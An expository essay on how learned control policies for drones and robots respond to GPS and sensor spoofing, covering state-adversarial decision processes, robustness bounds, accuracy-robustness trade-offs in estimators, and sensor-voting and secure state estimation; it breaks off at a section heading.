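# Capability and robustness to sensor spoofing in learned control policies

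## What a control policy senses and what spoofing changes

A control policy is a rule that turns a machine's sensor readings into its next motor command. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand, but for drones, robot arms and cars they now often train a neural network to learn the rule, either by trial and error or from recordings of a skilled operator. The network gets information about the world only through the sensors, and some sensors respond to signals that an outsider can imitate. In sensor spoofing, an attacker makes a sensor output a plausible but false value, often for a long time and on a single channel. This changes the machine's behavior without changing its software.

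Spoofing is well documented in satellite navigation (GPS and similar systems, collectively called GNSS). EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes it from jamming. A jammer transmits interference that stops receivers from locking onto the satellites, and crews usually notice at once because their systems lose the signal. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that cause the receiver to compute a wrong position. Crews may take longer to detect this, so EASA considers spoofing the greater safety risk. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from the trade association of air navigation service providers, reports thousands of interference events a day worldwide, after a rapid rise that began in late 2023. Both reports concern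 crewed aviation, where pilots and controllers can check the satellite position against radio beacons and radar, whereas an autonomous drone has only the checks its designers built in.

### The control loop

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, describe control as a loop. At time t the world is in a state sₜ, which for a drone includes its true position and speed and the location of every obstacle. The sensors deliver an observation xₜ, which depends on the state but rarely contains all of it. The policy, written π, maps xₜ (or a history of observations) to an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, which depends on sₜ and aₜ, and the loop starts again:

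sₜ → xₜ → aₜ → sₜ₊₁

An observation attack replaces xₜ with a false x′ₜ but leaves the true state sₜ unchanged. The policy chooses its action based on x′ₜ, while the next state still depends on sₜ and that action. The attack therefore has no effect at that step unless it changes the action. Researchers often model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary replaces the state the agent sees.

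Two common scores for a policy are its return and its success rate. The return adds up numerical rewards over an attempt, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A drone might earn 100 points for reaching its goal and lose 100 for a collision and 1 for each step. The success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task, so it reflects only what the definition of success includes. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) counted a simulated drone mission as a success if the drone arrived within 500 decision steps, and they warn against reading the success rate as a measure of collision-free flight.

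In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error, without being told which actions were right. It acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected return. After training, engineers freeze the parameters in most applications and move the policy to real hardware, where friction, sensor noise and much else differ from the simulator. Researchers call this difference the reality gap.

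In imitation learning, a person or an existing controller demonstrates the task while a computer records each observation and the action that followed. In behavior cloning, the simplest form, the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label. Vision-language-action (VLA) models apply the same idea with large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Sensors normally give accurate readings during demonstrations, so the recordings seldom show the right action for a false reading.

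### A drone with a drifting position

Suppose a drone has to reach a goal at known coordinates through unmapped obstacles. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes a network structure that most of the recent learned systems for this task share. A camera supplies a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance. Several network layers condense the image into a short list of features. The network then adds the distance to the goal and its direction relative to the drone's heading, and the remaining layers compute a velocity command from the combined list.

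No sensor measures those two numbers. The onboard computer calculates them from the goal's coordinates and its own estimate of where the drone is:

distance = ‖goal − estimated position‖

relative direction = bearing from estimated position to goal − current heading

The estimate comes from an extended Kalman filter, a routine that combines several sensors. In PX4, an open-source autopilot in wide use, the filter first predicts the drone's new position from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Small errors in those measurements add up, so the filter then corrects the prediction with other readings, among them the satellite position:

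new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − reading expected from the prediction)

The gain K sets how far the filter moves its estimate toward the reading. If the satellite position is 2 meters from the prediction and K is 0.1, the estimate moves by 20 centimeters. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the filter ignores the reading. Jung and colleagues explain that a long run of ignored readings counts as a sign of spoofing or a fault.

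Combining sensors makes a vehicle less susceptible to faults in any single one, according to *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)*, a documentation page from the ArduPilot autopilot project. With its default single filter, however, PX4 protects against some faults, such as loss of data, but not against sensor errors too large for the filter and control loops to compensate for.

Suppose the goal is 100 meters due north, and the reported position drifts slowly east until it is 20 meters off. Each new reading differs only slightly from the prediction, so the filter treats the difference as ordinary error. The computer now places the drone 20 meters east of its true position. It calculates that the goal is 102 meters away (√(100² + 20²)) and about 11 degrees west of north, so the policy steers left. If the offset stays constant, the flight ends when the calculated distance reaches zero, with the drone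 20 meters west of its goal, even though every action was correct for the position the computer had calculated.

The camera images stay accurate throughout, so the drone may still steer around a wall in its path. This depends on how the network weighs the image against the goal direction, which training alone determined. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example without a camera, in which a car plans its route from a GPS position, ignores the error in that position, and drives into a wall.

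### Noise, failure, perturbation and spoofing

Every working sensor has random noise. For a standard satellite receiver, PX4 lists a typical standard deviation of 0.8 meters in horizontal position. Nobody chooses these errors, and they fall on all sides of the true value, so averaging reduces them. Averaging sixteen independent readings would reduce the standard deviation from 0.8 meters to 0.2. Real satellite errors are partly correlated from one second to the next, so averaging still helps, but by less.

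A failed sensor stops reporting, repeats its last value or returns nonsense. Although a person causes jamming, it affects the controller in the same way as a sensor failure because no data arrives. Software can easily detect missing data and switch to another source. A frozen value takes longer to detect, particularly when the vehicle is barely moving.

In a small worst-case perturbation, the attacker may change every coordinate of the observation, but none by more than a perturbation budget ε, so |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each coordinate i. The attacker looks for the observation that most changes the policy's action or most lowers its return. A standard shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each coordinate would push the output the way the attacker wants, then moves each one by ε in that direction. Tiny changes can matter because their effects add up. In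 a simplified case, a steering command is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with weight 0.01. Random errors of size 0.01 mostly cancel and shift the command by about 0.01 (0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000). Errors of the same size that all push the command the same way shift it by 1, a hundred times as much.

Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary to states near the true one, such as those within a sensor's bounded measurement error. They point out that without this budget, an adversary could turn any state into any other, and the problem could become trivial because the observation might carry no information about the world.

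Sustained spoofing reverses most of these features. It typically alters one channel and leaves the others unchanged. The error can be large; in the drone example it is 20 meters, which is 25 times the receiver's ordinary noise. It also persists in one direction for many steps, so averaging does not remove it. Each reported position is one the drone could occupy, so the error can be detected only by comparing that position with other sensors or with the drone's earlier movement.

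Most experiments on learned policies test small perturbations, and Schott and colleagues note that attacks on observations usually stay within a limit ε. In the field, the threat is more often sustained spoofing, and neither robustness nor fragility under small perturbations automatically carries over to it. A policy whose action hardly changes when every input moves by ε is robust to small perturbations, but a spoofed shift of 20 meters is far outside that limit. A policy insensitive to position on that scale would be useless, because a drone that really were 20 meters further east *should* fly a different heading. Conversely, a spoofer who controls only the position may be unable to provoke the abrupt maneuvers that an attacker who controls every pixel can. In the simulations of Panda and colleagues, one drone policy trained on computed perturbations also withstood spoofing, while several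 other hardened policies did worse than the unhardened one. Tests limited to ε are therefore informative about how fragile learned policies are, but they are weak predictors of how a particular policy will fare under a drifting GPS position.

### Capability, robustness and resilience

Capability, or nominal performance, is how well a policy does its task when its sensors are not being spoofed. Robustness is how much performance and safety the policy keeps under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because a policy can be robust to a 2-meter offset but fail under a 20-meter one.

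Resilience is a property of the whole system, including its detectors and backup sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) assume that some attacks will succeed and ask whether the system maintains its critical functions and recovers. They measure the time from the first successful attack to recovery, the worst loss of performance in between, and the performance gap that remains afterwards. A system can be fairly resilient even if its policy is not robust to spoofing. For example, a drone might drift 15 meters off course before a monitor rejects the satellite signal, then continue on camera and inertial sensors and land 3 meters from its goal instead of 1.

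Researchers can compare policies by their retained share, which is performance under attack divided by performance without it. If a policy reaches its goal in 95 of 100 flights without spoofing and 38 of 100 with it, its retained share is 38/95, or 0.40. Researchers should also report the raw figures, because a policy with a higher retained share can still succeed less often under attack. For example, a policy that succeeds in 50 of 100 flights without spoofing and 35 of 100 with it has a retained share of 0.70, but it reaches its goal in fewer spoofed flights than the first policy.

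The retained share is unreliable when honest performance is near zero. A policy that succeeds in 4 of 100 honest flights and 3 of 100 spoofed ones has a retained share of 0.75, which looks respectable even though the policy almost always fails, and one more spoofed success would raise it to 1.00. The ratio can also mislead when returns are negative. In the video game Pong, a common test for learning agents, scores run from −21 to +21. An agent that scores −5 with honest observations and −21 under attack has a retained share of 4.2, as if the attack had quadrupled its performance. Counting points above the worst possible score gives a more sensible result of 0/16, or zero. Many tasks have no known worst score, and for those it is better to report the two returns separately.

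Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the policy. A white-box attack uses the policy's parameters, for instance to compute the gradients that the fast gradient sign method needs. A black-box attack doesn't use the parameters; the attacker may watch the policy's behavior, send it trial inputs, or train a substitute network and attack that instead. The attacker in a white-box test is unusually well informed, so the test is demanding but gives a poor estimate of how often attacks will succeed in practice. GPS spoofing is normally black-box, because the spoofer can feed the policy a false position through the receiver without knowing anything about the network.

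### Two answers

One view is that more capable policies are also more robust. Sensors are imperfect even without spoofing, and a policy that performs well across many levels of noise, friction and lighting must have learned not to depend too heavily on any single reading. If it receives a history of observations, it can in principle detect that the satellite position moved east while the inertial sensors recorded no such movement. Some evidence supports this view. Schott and colleagues cite work in which networks with memory limited the effect of a disturbance to a single observation. They also cite a proof that one family of reinforcement learning methods, which encourages varied actions as well as high return, produces policies that are robust to certain changes in the environment's dynamics, though the proof does not cover false observations. Zhang and colleagues found that training for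 robustness noticeably improved ordinary performance in several of their test environments, which suggests that the two goals need not conflict.

The other view is that resistance to false readings is a separate design goal. Return on unspoofed readings does not measure how a policy responds to false ones, so two policies with the same score may respond to spoofing quite differently. High capability could even make a policy more vulnerable. A satellite position accurate to 0.8 meters is very useful for locating the goal, so training on unspoofed readings will favor a policy that relies on it. Larger networks can be less robust, according to work that Schott and colleagues cite, and attacks have succeeded against reinforcement learning agents despite superhuman results on many tasks. On this view, designers have to add adversarial training (training on observations that an attacker has altered),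 smoothness regularization (a penalty on how much the action changes when the observation changes within the budget), or detectors and backup sensors outside the policy.

The two views predict different results when policies of increasing capability, none of them trained against attacks, face the same attack. If capability is enough, the most capable policies should lose little performance. An intermediate result is that capability might help against brief or small errors but fail against a long, consistent drift. The comparison works only if capability keeps its narrow meaning, which excludes performance under spoofing. Including that performance would make the first view true by definition and therefore of no use to a drone designer.

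## Why training for performance leaves robustness open

A small formal model is enough to prove that a high score on accurate observations does not guarantee a high score on spoofed ones.

### A decision process with false observations

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ, and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an SA-MDP by adding, for every state s, a set B(s) of states that an adversary may report when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that maps each state s to a state ν(s) in B(s). The policy draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the next state is drawn from p(s′|s, a), using the true state s.

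The set B(s) can describe many attackers. For an attacker with a perturbation budget of ε, it contains every state within ε of the true one in each coordinate. For a GPS spoofer, it would contain states that differ from the true one only in position, possibly by a large distance. The function ν must be a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. This suits attacks computed separately for each observation against a network with fixed parameters. A GPS offset that grows over time fits the definition only if the state includes elapsed time.

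To find the worst adversary for a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues treat the adversary as the agent. Its action is the choice of a false state, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard theorems apply: a worst adversary exists, and it gains nothing by acting at random. The policy's value under that adversary, Ṽ, satisfies

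Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

and a computer can solve this by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The minimum is what separates the SA-MDP from the usual model of imperfect sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each wrong reading has a fixed probability.

### An optimal policy that scores zero

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues work through a system with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and two actions, stay and move. Moving leads from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃, and from S₃ back to S₁. The reward is 1 for moving out of S₁ and for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed transitions conflict with the rewards in two states. The version here produces the values the paper reports.) The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

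With accurate observations, the best policy moves in S₁ and stays in S₂ and S₃. It receives a reward at every step, so its return is 100 from any starting state. Now suppose the adversary may report any state in place of any other. It reports S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃. The policy then stays in S₁ and moves in S₂ and S₃, which is the wrong action every time, so its return is 0.

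A policy that chooses each action by tossing a fair coin ignores its observation, so the adversary cannot affect it. It takes the rewarded action half the time and earns a return of 50 with or without an attack. The table compares these two policies with two others that also ignore the observation.

| Policy | Honest return from S₁, S₂, S₃ | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
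| Toss a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one. The coin toss shows that this isn't true in an SA-MDP. Six of the eight deterministic policies in the example move in some states and stay in others. The adversary can reduce the return of each to zero by always reporting a state that triggers the wrong action. Always moving returns about 33 from every state, and always staying returns zero from S₁, so no deterministic policy matches the coin toss from all three starting states.

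The example also has no optimal policy, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Always staying returns the maximum of 100 from S₂ and S₃. Another policy can match that only if it also stays whenever the sensor reports S₂ or S₃, so to gain anything from S₁ it must sometimes move when the sensor reports S₁. But then the adversary can report S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃, which makes the policy leave those states and lowers its return from them. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter more.

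Both results concern stationary policies, which always apply the same rule to the current observation alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies with memory, or another definition of optimality, might avoid the problem. Memory would help a great deal in this example, because a policy with a record of starting in S₁ could move once, stay from then on, and get a return of 100 without using another observation.

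The adversary in the example is extreme because it can change the sensor's report without limit, and it must know both the true state and the policy to choose the worst report. A cruder attacker might make the sensor always report S₂. The honest optimum would then always stay, so it would lose all its reward starting from S₁ but none starting from S₂ or S₃. The example proves that a perfect honest score can coexist with complete failure under attack, but it does not show how often this happens in trained controllers.

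### What the return leaves undetermined

The honest return depends on the policy's actions only in states that it reaches. If an adversary reports a state that the policy never reaches, the policy's action there has no effect on the honest return. If the adversary reports a state that the policy does reach, training has probably determined an action that suits the reported state, but the true state may require a different one.

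A modified version of the three-state system shows how two equally capable policies can differ in robustness. In this version, the system always starts in S₁, and the adversary's only option is to report S₃ when the true state is S₂. Two policies both move in S₁ and stay in S₂. In S₃, policy A stays and policy B moves. Without the attack, neither ever reaches S₃, and both return 100. Under attack, policy A still returns 100. Policy B leaves S₂ as soon as it arrives, cycles through all three states with one reward every three steps, and returns 33.7. Exploration early in training might happen to favor policy A, but comparing the policies' returns from S₁ without the attack cannot distinguish them.

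Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage an attack can do. It depends on how much a false observation changes the policy's action probabilities, which they measure by the total variation distance:

D(s, ŝ) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)|

This distance is 0 if the false observation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It is 1 if the two observations lead to entirely different actions. Let D_max be its largest value over all states s and all permitted false states ŝ in B(s). Then

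largest loss of return ≤ α × D_max, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|

and max|R| is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and uses an earlier inequality that limits how far the returns of two policies can differ when they choose similar actions. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² has an intuitive explanation. About 1/(1 − γ) steps carry substantial weight in the return, the attack can alter the action at each of them, and each altered action can affect the rewards of a similar number of later steps.

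That factor makes the limit very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so even without the bound, no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is informative only if 19,802 × D_max is less than 200, so no permitted false observation may change the action probabilities by more than about 1%. If the largest change is 0.1%, the bound limits the loss to about 20. The cutoff is roughly 1 − γ, so it is higher for tasks where only the near future counts, such as about 11% at γ = 0.9.

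Continuous commands raise a further difficulty because, when a deterministic policy outputs a speed, even a tiny shift in that speed counts as a completely different action, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues handle this by treating the command as the center of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small shift d in the command then changes the distribution by roughly 0.4 × d/σ. If σ is 0.2 meters per second, a 1% change corresponds to a shift of half a centimeter per second. Few policies that make real use of a sensor would change their speed so little across a wide range of false readings.

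A policy that exceeds the cutoff may still lose very little, because many changes of action are harmless. The bound gives a sufficient condition for robustness: if the actions barely change anywhere in B(s), no attack within B(s) can do much damage. Smoothness regularization trains for that condition. The ordinary training objective has no term for D_max, so a policy can reach the maximum return whether D_max is 0.001 or 1.

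### Safety limits without a margin

The explicit safety limits that designers often add to a task may not supply the missing robustness. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. In safe reinforcement learning, unsafe behavior incurs a cost separate from the reward, and the expected discounted sum of these costs must not exceed an allowance κ. The optimal policy has the highest return among the policies that stay within this allowance.

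Liu and colleagues call a problem "tempting" if some policy that exceeds the cost limit κ would earn a higher return than the optimal policy within the limit. Suppose a delivery drone earns more reward for arriving sooner and incurs a cost for flying close to buildings. If it could arrive sooner by exceeding the limit, the problem is tempting. Liu and colleagues prove that in every tempting problem, the optimal policy's expected cost equals κ exactly.

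The proof is by contradiction, shown here with invented numbers. Let the allowance be 10, and suppose the optimal policy has a return of 100 and a cost of 6. Because the problem is tempting, there is a second policy with a higher return, 140, and a cost above the allowance, 26. A third policy chooses randomly between them at the start of each flight, following the second with probability 0.2 and the first with probability 0.8. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 6 = 10, which is within the allowance, and its expected return is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 100 = 108, which is above 100. The first policy was therefore not optimal. The same construction works whenever a supposedly optimal policy leaves some of the allowance unused.

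This proof needs a policy that can make a random choice at the start of an episode and remember it until the end, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the policy class to include policies that remember one value. They say this is unnecessary in most environments, because the ordinary class already contains a policy exactly at the limit. The result concerns an average over many episodes, so the total for any single flight may be above or below κ. A trained policy is only approximately optimal, so it may stop short of the limit by accident.

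If a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit, any attack that raises it makes the policy unsafe. Whether such an attack exists depends on the perturbation set. An adversary limited to very small perturbations might be unable to change any action that affects the cost, and Liu and colleagues' guarantees for their attacks assume a large enough set.

One of those attacks tries to *increase* the policy's return. An optimal policy has the highest return of any policy that stays within the safety limit, so if false observations raise its return, they must also make it unsafe. In one of the simulated tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost above a speed threshold. If a sensor reported too low a speed, the robot could speed up past the threshold and earn more reward, which would look like an improvement to an operator who monitored only the return.

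Liu and colleagues also limit how far an attack can raise the cost. They assume that the action distribution changes by at most L for each unit of change in the observation. If the adversary falsifies a single observation by at most ε, the expected cost rises by no more than

2Lε × [p × C + γC/(1 − γ)]

where C is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. Liu and colleagues interpret the term with p as a reason to keep a safe distance from danger. At γ = 0.99, however, this term is at most C, while the other is 99C. The bound therefore offers little evidence for the value of distance, and depends almost entirely on the policy's smoothness and the size of the attack. When the adversary attacks every step, the corresponding bound is even looser than the one for returns. At γ = 0.99 it stops being informative once Lε exceeds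 about 0.25%.

### Where accuracy and robustness conflict

The SA-MDP results allow a policy to be both capable and robust, but the two goals conflict in some linear systems. Control theorists have known of related problems since the 1970s. For a machine with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator minimizes the expected value of a quadratic function of the machine's state and control effort. It combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, with a linear rule that converts the estimate into a command.

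*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites John Doyle's 1978 finding that linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulators can be arbitrarily fragile to small changes in the dynamics. Doyle's result concerns errors in the model of the machine, such as a motor that responds slightly more strongly than the designer assumed, so it is not direct evidence about spoofing. It is still relevant to learned policies. An LQG regulator is already optimal for its assumed conditions, so more optimization under those conditions would not remove its fragility.

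In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved a trade-off between an estimator's accuracy and its robustness to unexpected sensor noise. They studied estimators of the same general form as the PX4 filter, with a constant gain K. They measured accuracy by the estimator's mean squared error under the expected noise, and sensitivity by how quickly that error grows if the sensor becomes noisier than expected.

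Al Makdah and colleagues showed that the lowest sensitivity an estimator can achieve always falls as the permitted error rises. The Kalman filter has the smallest error, so it is the most sensitive estimator on the resulting curve. For the stable systems in their main theorem, the estimator at the other end of the curve has K = 0. It ignores the sensor, so changes in the sensor's noise cannot affect it, but its estimates are the least accurate on the curve.

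Al Makdah and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that followed a path using position measurements from a camera. A controller with a Kalman filter followed the path more closely than one with a less sensitive filter when the measurement noise had the expected variance of 0.1, but less closely when they increased the variance to 2.5. The theorem covers this kind of increase in random noise and averages over all the possible errors, which they distinguish from a single worst-case perturbation. The theorem also does not cover a steady offset, the typical effect of GPS spoofing.

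A simple calculation shows that a similar conflict arises with a steady offset. Suppose two sensors measure the same position with independent errors, whose variances are 1 and 9. A controller estimates the position by giving the better sensor a weight w and the noisier sensor a weight 1 − w. If an attacker adds a constant bias b to the better sensor, the mean squared error is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 9 + (w × b)²

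With b = 0, the error is smallest at w = 0.9. The table compares this with other weights, using a bias of 10.

| Weights (better / noisier sensor) | Error with honest sensors | Better sensor biased by 10 | Noisier sensor biased by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 | 81.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.0 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 0 / 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 109.0 |

The most accurate weighting relies heavily on the better sensor, so an attack on that sensor does great damage. Equal weights reduce the damage by two thirds but nearly triple the error when there is no attack. Which weighting is more robust depends on which sensor the attacker can reach. If the attacker biases the noisier sensor instead, the original weights give an error of 1.9, compared with 27.5 for equal weights.

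The conflict is also mild at first. Moving from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the honest error by only 0.1 but lowers the error under attack on the better sensor by 16.9. Any smooth error curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small step away from the optimum adds little error. In the equations of Al Makdah and colleagues, too, sensitivity falls steeply close to the Kalman filter for each unit of accuracy the designer gives up.

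How much performance a controller must give up for robustness depends on the machine. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares the optimal controller for random disturbances with one designed for a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances, and calculates how much worse the second performs when only random disturbances occur. This loss is small if the controls can easily push every part of the machine's state, and large if disturbances can strongly excite some part of the state while the ordinary optimal controller is running. The loss also shrinks as the assumed adversary becomes weaker, in proportion to the fourth power of the parameter that limits the adversary.

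The disturbances in the 2022 paper push on the machine itself, as a gust of wind would, and the controller always knows the true state. The 2023 paper adds adversarial errors in the measurements. For state estimation, it finds a similar pattern, in which the performance given up for robustness depends on how well the measurements reveal each part of the state. In simulations, the trade-off was most severe for machines that were both hard to control and hard to measure. Both sets of bounds assume an adversary who is penalized for each disturbance. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off would depend on the system in a similar way if the adversary had a fixed budget instead, and their simulations support this.

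### How far the argument reaches

These trade-offs apply to linear estimators and controllers, but neural networks can respond in ways that no linear rule can. In the two-sensor example, suppose the designer knows that an attacker can spoof only the more accurate sensor. Without spoofing, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The controller could normally use the 0.9/0.1 weights, but switch entirely to the noisier sensor whenever the readings differ by more than three standard deviations, or about 9.5.

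This rule raises the error without spoofing from 0.9 to about 1.1. If the attacker adds a bias of 30, the controller almost always switches, and the error is about 9, compared with 729.9 under the fixed weights. The rule is much less effective against smaller biases. A bias of 10 goes undetected more than two fifths of the time, and the average error is about 40. A nonlinear policy can therefore avoid much of the trade-off that linear policies face when the attack is large and another sensor gives a conflicting reading. Ordinary training may not find such a rule, because the switch slightly increases the error when no sensor is spoofed.

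Ordinary sensor noise is a better reason to expect some robustness from capable policies. A policy that swerved in response to noise would lose return, so training constrains its actions near the true state. But this constraint covers only errors about the size of the noise, and it applies to average performance, whereas D_max depends on the worst observation.

Robustness also does not have to reduce performance. In the modified three-state system, policy A is more robust than policy B and has the same honest return. No policy can have a higher honest return than an optimal one. Zhang and colleagues improved ordinary performance by training for robustness, so the standard policies were not optimal. The theorems about optimal policies may therefore describe real trained networks only loosely.

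Finally, designers can include attacks in the training conditions, so that the policy is optimized for them. Suppose they expect a bias of 10 on the better sensor in 1% of cases and choose fixed weights to minimize the average error. The best weight on that sensor falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The honest error rises to 0.97, and the error under attack falls from 81.9 to 67.9. If they expect the attack in 10% of cases, the best weight is 0.45, with an honest error of 2.9 and an error under attack of 23.2. But this protection is specific to the attack used in training. If the attacker biases the noisier sensor by 10 instead, the weights chosen for the 10% case give an error of 33.2, compared with 1.9 for the weights chosen without considering attacks.

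## What no policy can infer from spoofed readings alone

A more capable policy can make better use of its readings, but no policy, even a perfect one, can respond differently to two situations in which all the readings are the same.

Suppose a delivery drone flies along a straight street toward a landing pad at the 130-meter mark. Its two position sensors report 100 and 160 meters. An attacker has falsified one of them, and the drone has no other information about its position. If the 160 is false, the drone has to fly 30 meters forward. If the 100 is false, it has to fly 30 meters back. The policy receives the same two numbers either way, so it chooses the same action, which is wrong in at least one of the two cases. If it averaged the readings, it would get 130 and land immediately, 30 meters from the pad in both cases.

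More generally, let s and s′ be two true states that produce the same observation x. The policy draws its action from π(a|x), which is identical in both. If no action succeeds in both states, then

P(success in s) + P(success in s′) ≤ 1

and the policy fails at least half the time in one of them. Memory makes no difference if the two situations have produced the same readings all along, because x can stand for the whole history. The argument also makes no assumption about the size of the network or how long it trained.

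The limit matters only when the two states require different actions. Hovering may be safe at both 100 and 160 meters, so the drone can avoid a crash without identifying the true reading, although it won't deliver the parcel. A policy can also act on the likelier state. If the 160-meter reading is the false one in 99% of such conflicts, flying forward is right 99% of the time. But an attacker who knows this and can reach either sensor will falsify the one the policy trusts.

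### A majority of sensors

Suppose a third sensor reports 101 meters, and the attacker controls at most one of the three. If honest sensors agree to within a few meters, the 160 must be false, because if it were true, both of the other readings would be false. The median of 100, 101 and 160 is 101, close to the true position, while the mean is 120.3. The table shows what happens if the attacker replaces the 160 with other values.

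| False reading | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100.4 | 100.5 | 100.4 |
| 160 | 120.3 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 400.3 | 101 |
| −1,000 | −266.3 | 100 |

The attacker can move the mean as far as they like, but the median always stays between the two unspoofed readings, so its error is at most the larger of their two errors.

This protection fails if the attacker controls two of the three sensors and makes both report 160. With four sensors and two false readings, the drone might receive 100, 100, 160 and 160, which is the original problem again. To outvote q false readings of the same quantity, a system needs at least 2q + 1 sensors. Extra sensors help only if the attacker cannot falsify them all at once. Three satellite receivers on one drone might all accept the same counterfeit signal. They would then count as three attacked sensors.

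### Secure state estimation

Most vehicles don't carry several copies of every sensor. They have sensors that measure different quantities, such as position and speed, so a simple vote is impossible. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when the state is still recoverable. They studied linear systems of the form

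xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ + eₜ

where the state xₜ is a list of n numbers and yₜ contains the readings of p sensors. The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds eₜ, which can take any value for the attacked sensors and is zero for the rest.

A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. A position sensor makes both position and speed observable, because the difference between two positions gives the speed. A speed sensor alone leaves the position unknown, because a drone can fly at 10 meters per second anywhere along the street.

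Fawzi and colleagues proved that the state can be recovered despite any attack on up to q sensors if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. The factor of two comes from comparing two possible states. Suppose their readings only ever differ on 2q sensors, split into groups G and H of q each. If the first state is real, an attacker who controls G can make it report the second state's readings. If the second state is real, an attacker who controls H can make it report the first state's readings. Both attacks produce identical readings, so no method can tell which state is real.

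Now suppose at least 2q + 1 sensors would read differently in the two states. If both states could explain the readings, each explanation would require at most q spoofed sensors, or at most 2q in total. At least one of the sensors that distinguish the states would then be unspoofed under both explanations, which is impossible because its reading can match only one state.

The type of sensor matters as well as the number. A drone with two position sensors and one speed sensor cannot withstand an attack on a single sensor, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed, and the position is no longer observable. More speed sensors would not help, but a third position sensor would.

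No system can tolerate attacks on half or more of its sensors, so the best possible system tolerates one attacked sensor out of three or four and two out of five or six. Fawzi and colleagues show that linear systems with randomly chosen values of A and C almost always reach this maximum. Vehicles are a special case because their equations contain exact zeros. For example, position has no effect on a speed sensor, which is why the drone with two position sensors falls short of the maximum.

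The theorem assumes that the estimator knows A, C and any control inputs exactly, that the readings contain no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Real drones are nonlinear and their readings are noisy, so the exact condition does not apply to them. The argument with groups G and H still works, because it requires only two situations whose readings differ on at most 2q sensors.

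Even when the readings contain enough information, a policy may fail to extract it. The best decoder in the paper searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could account for the readings. This search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and practical estimators use approximations. Mapping readings directly to commands does not avoid the problem. According to Fawzi and colleagues, if some controller can stabilize one of these linear systems despite attacks on its sensors, an estimator can also recover the state.

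### What memory and a model of motion add

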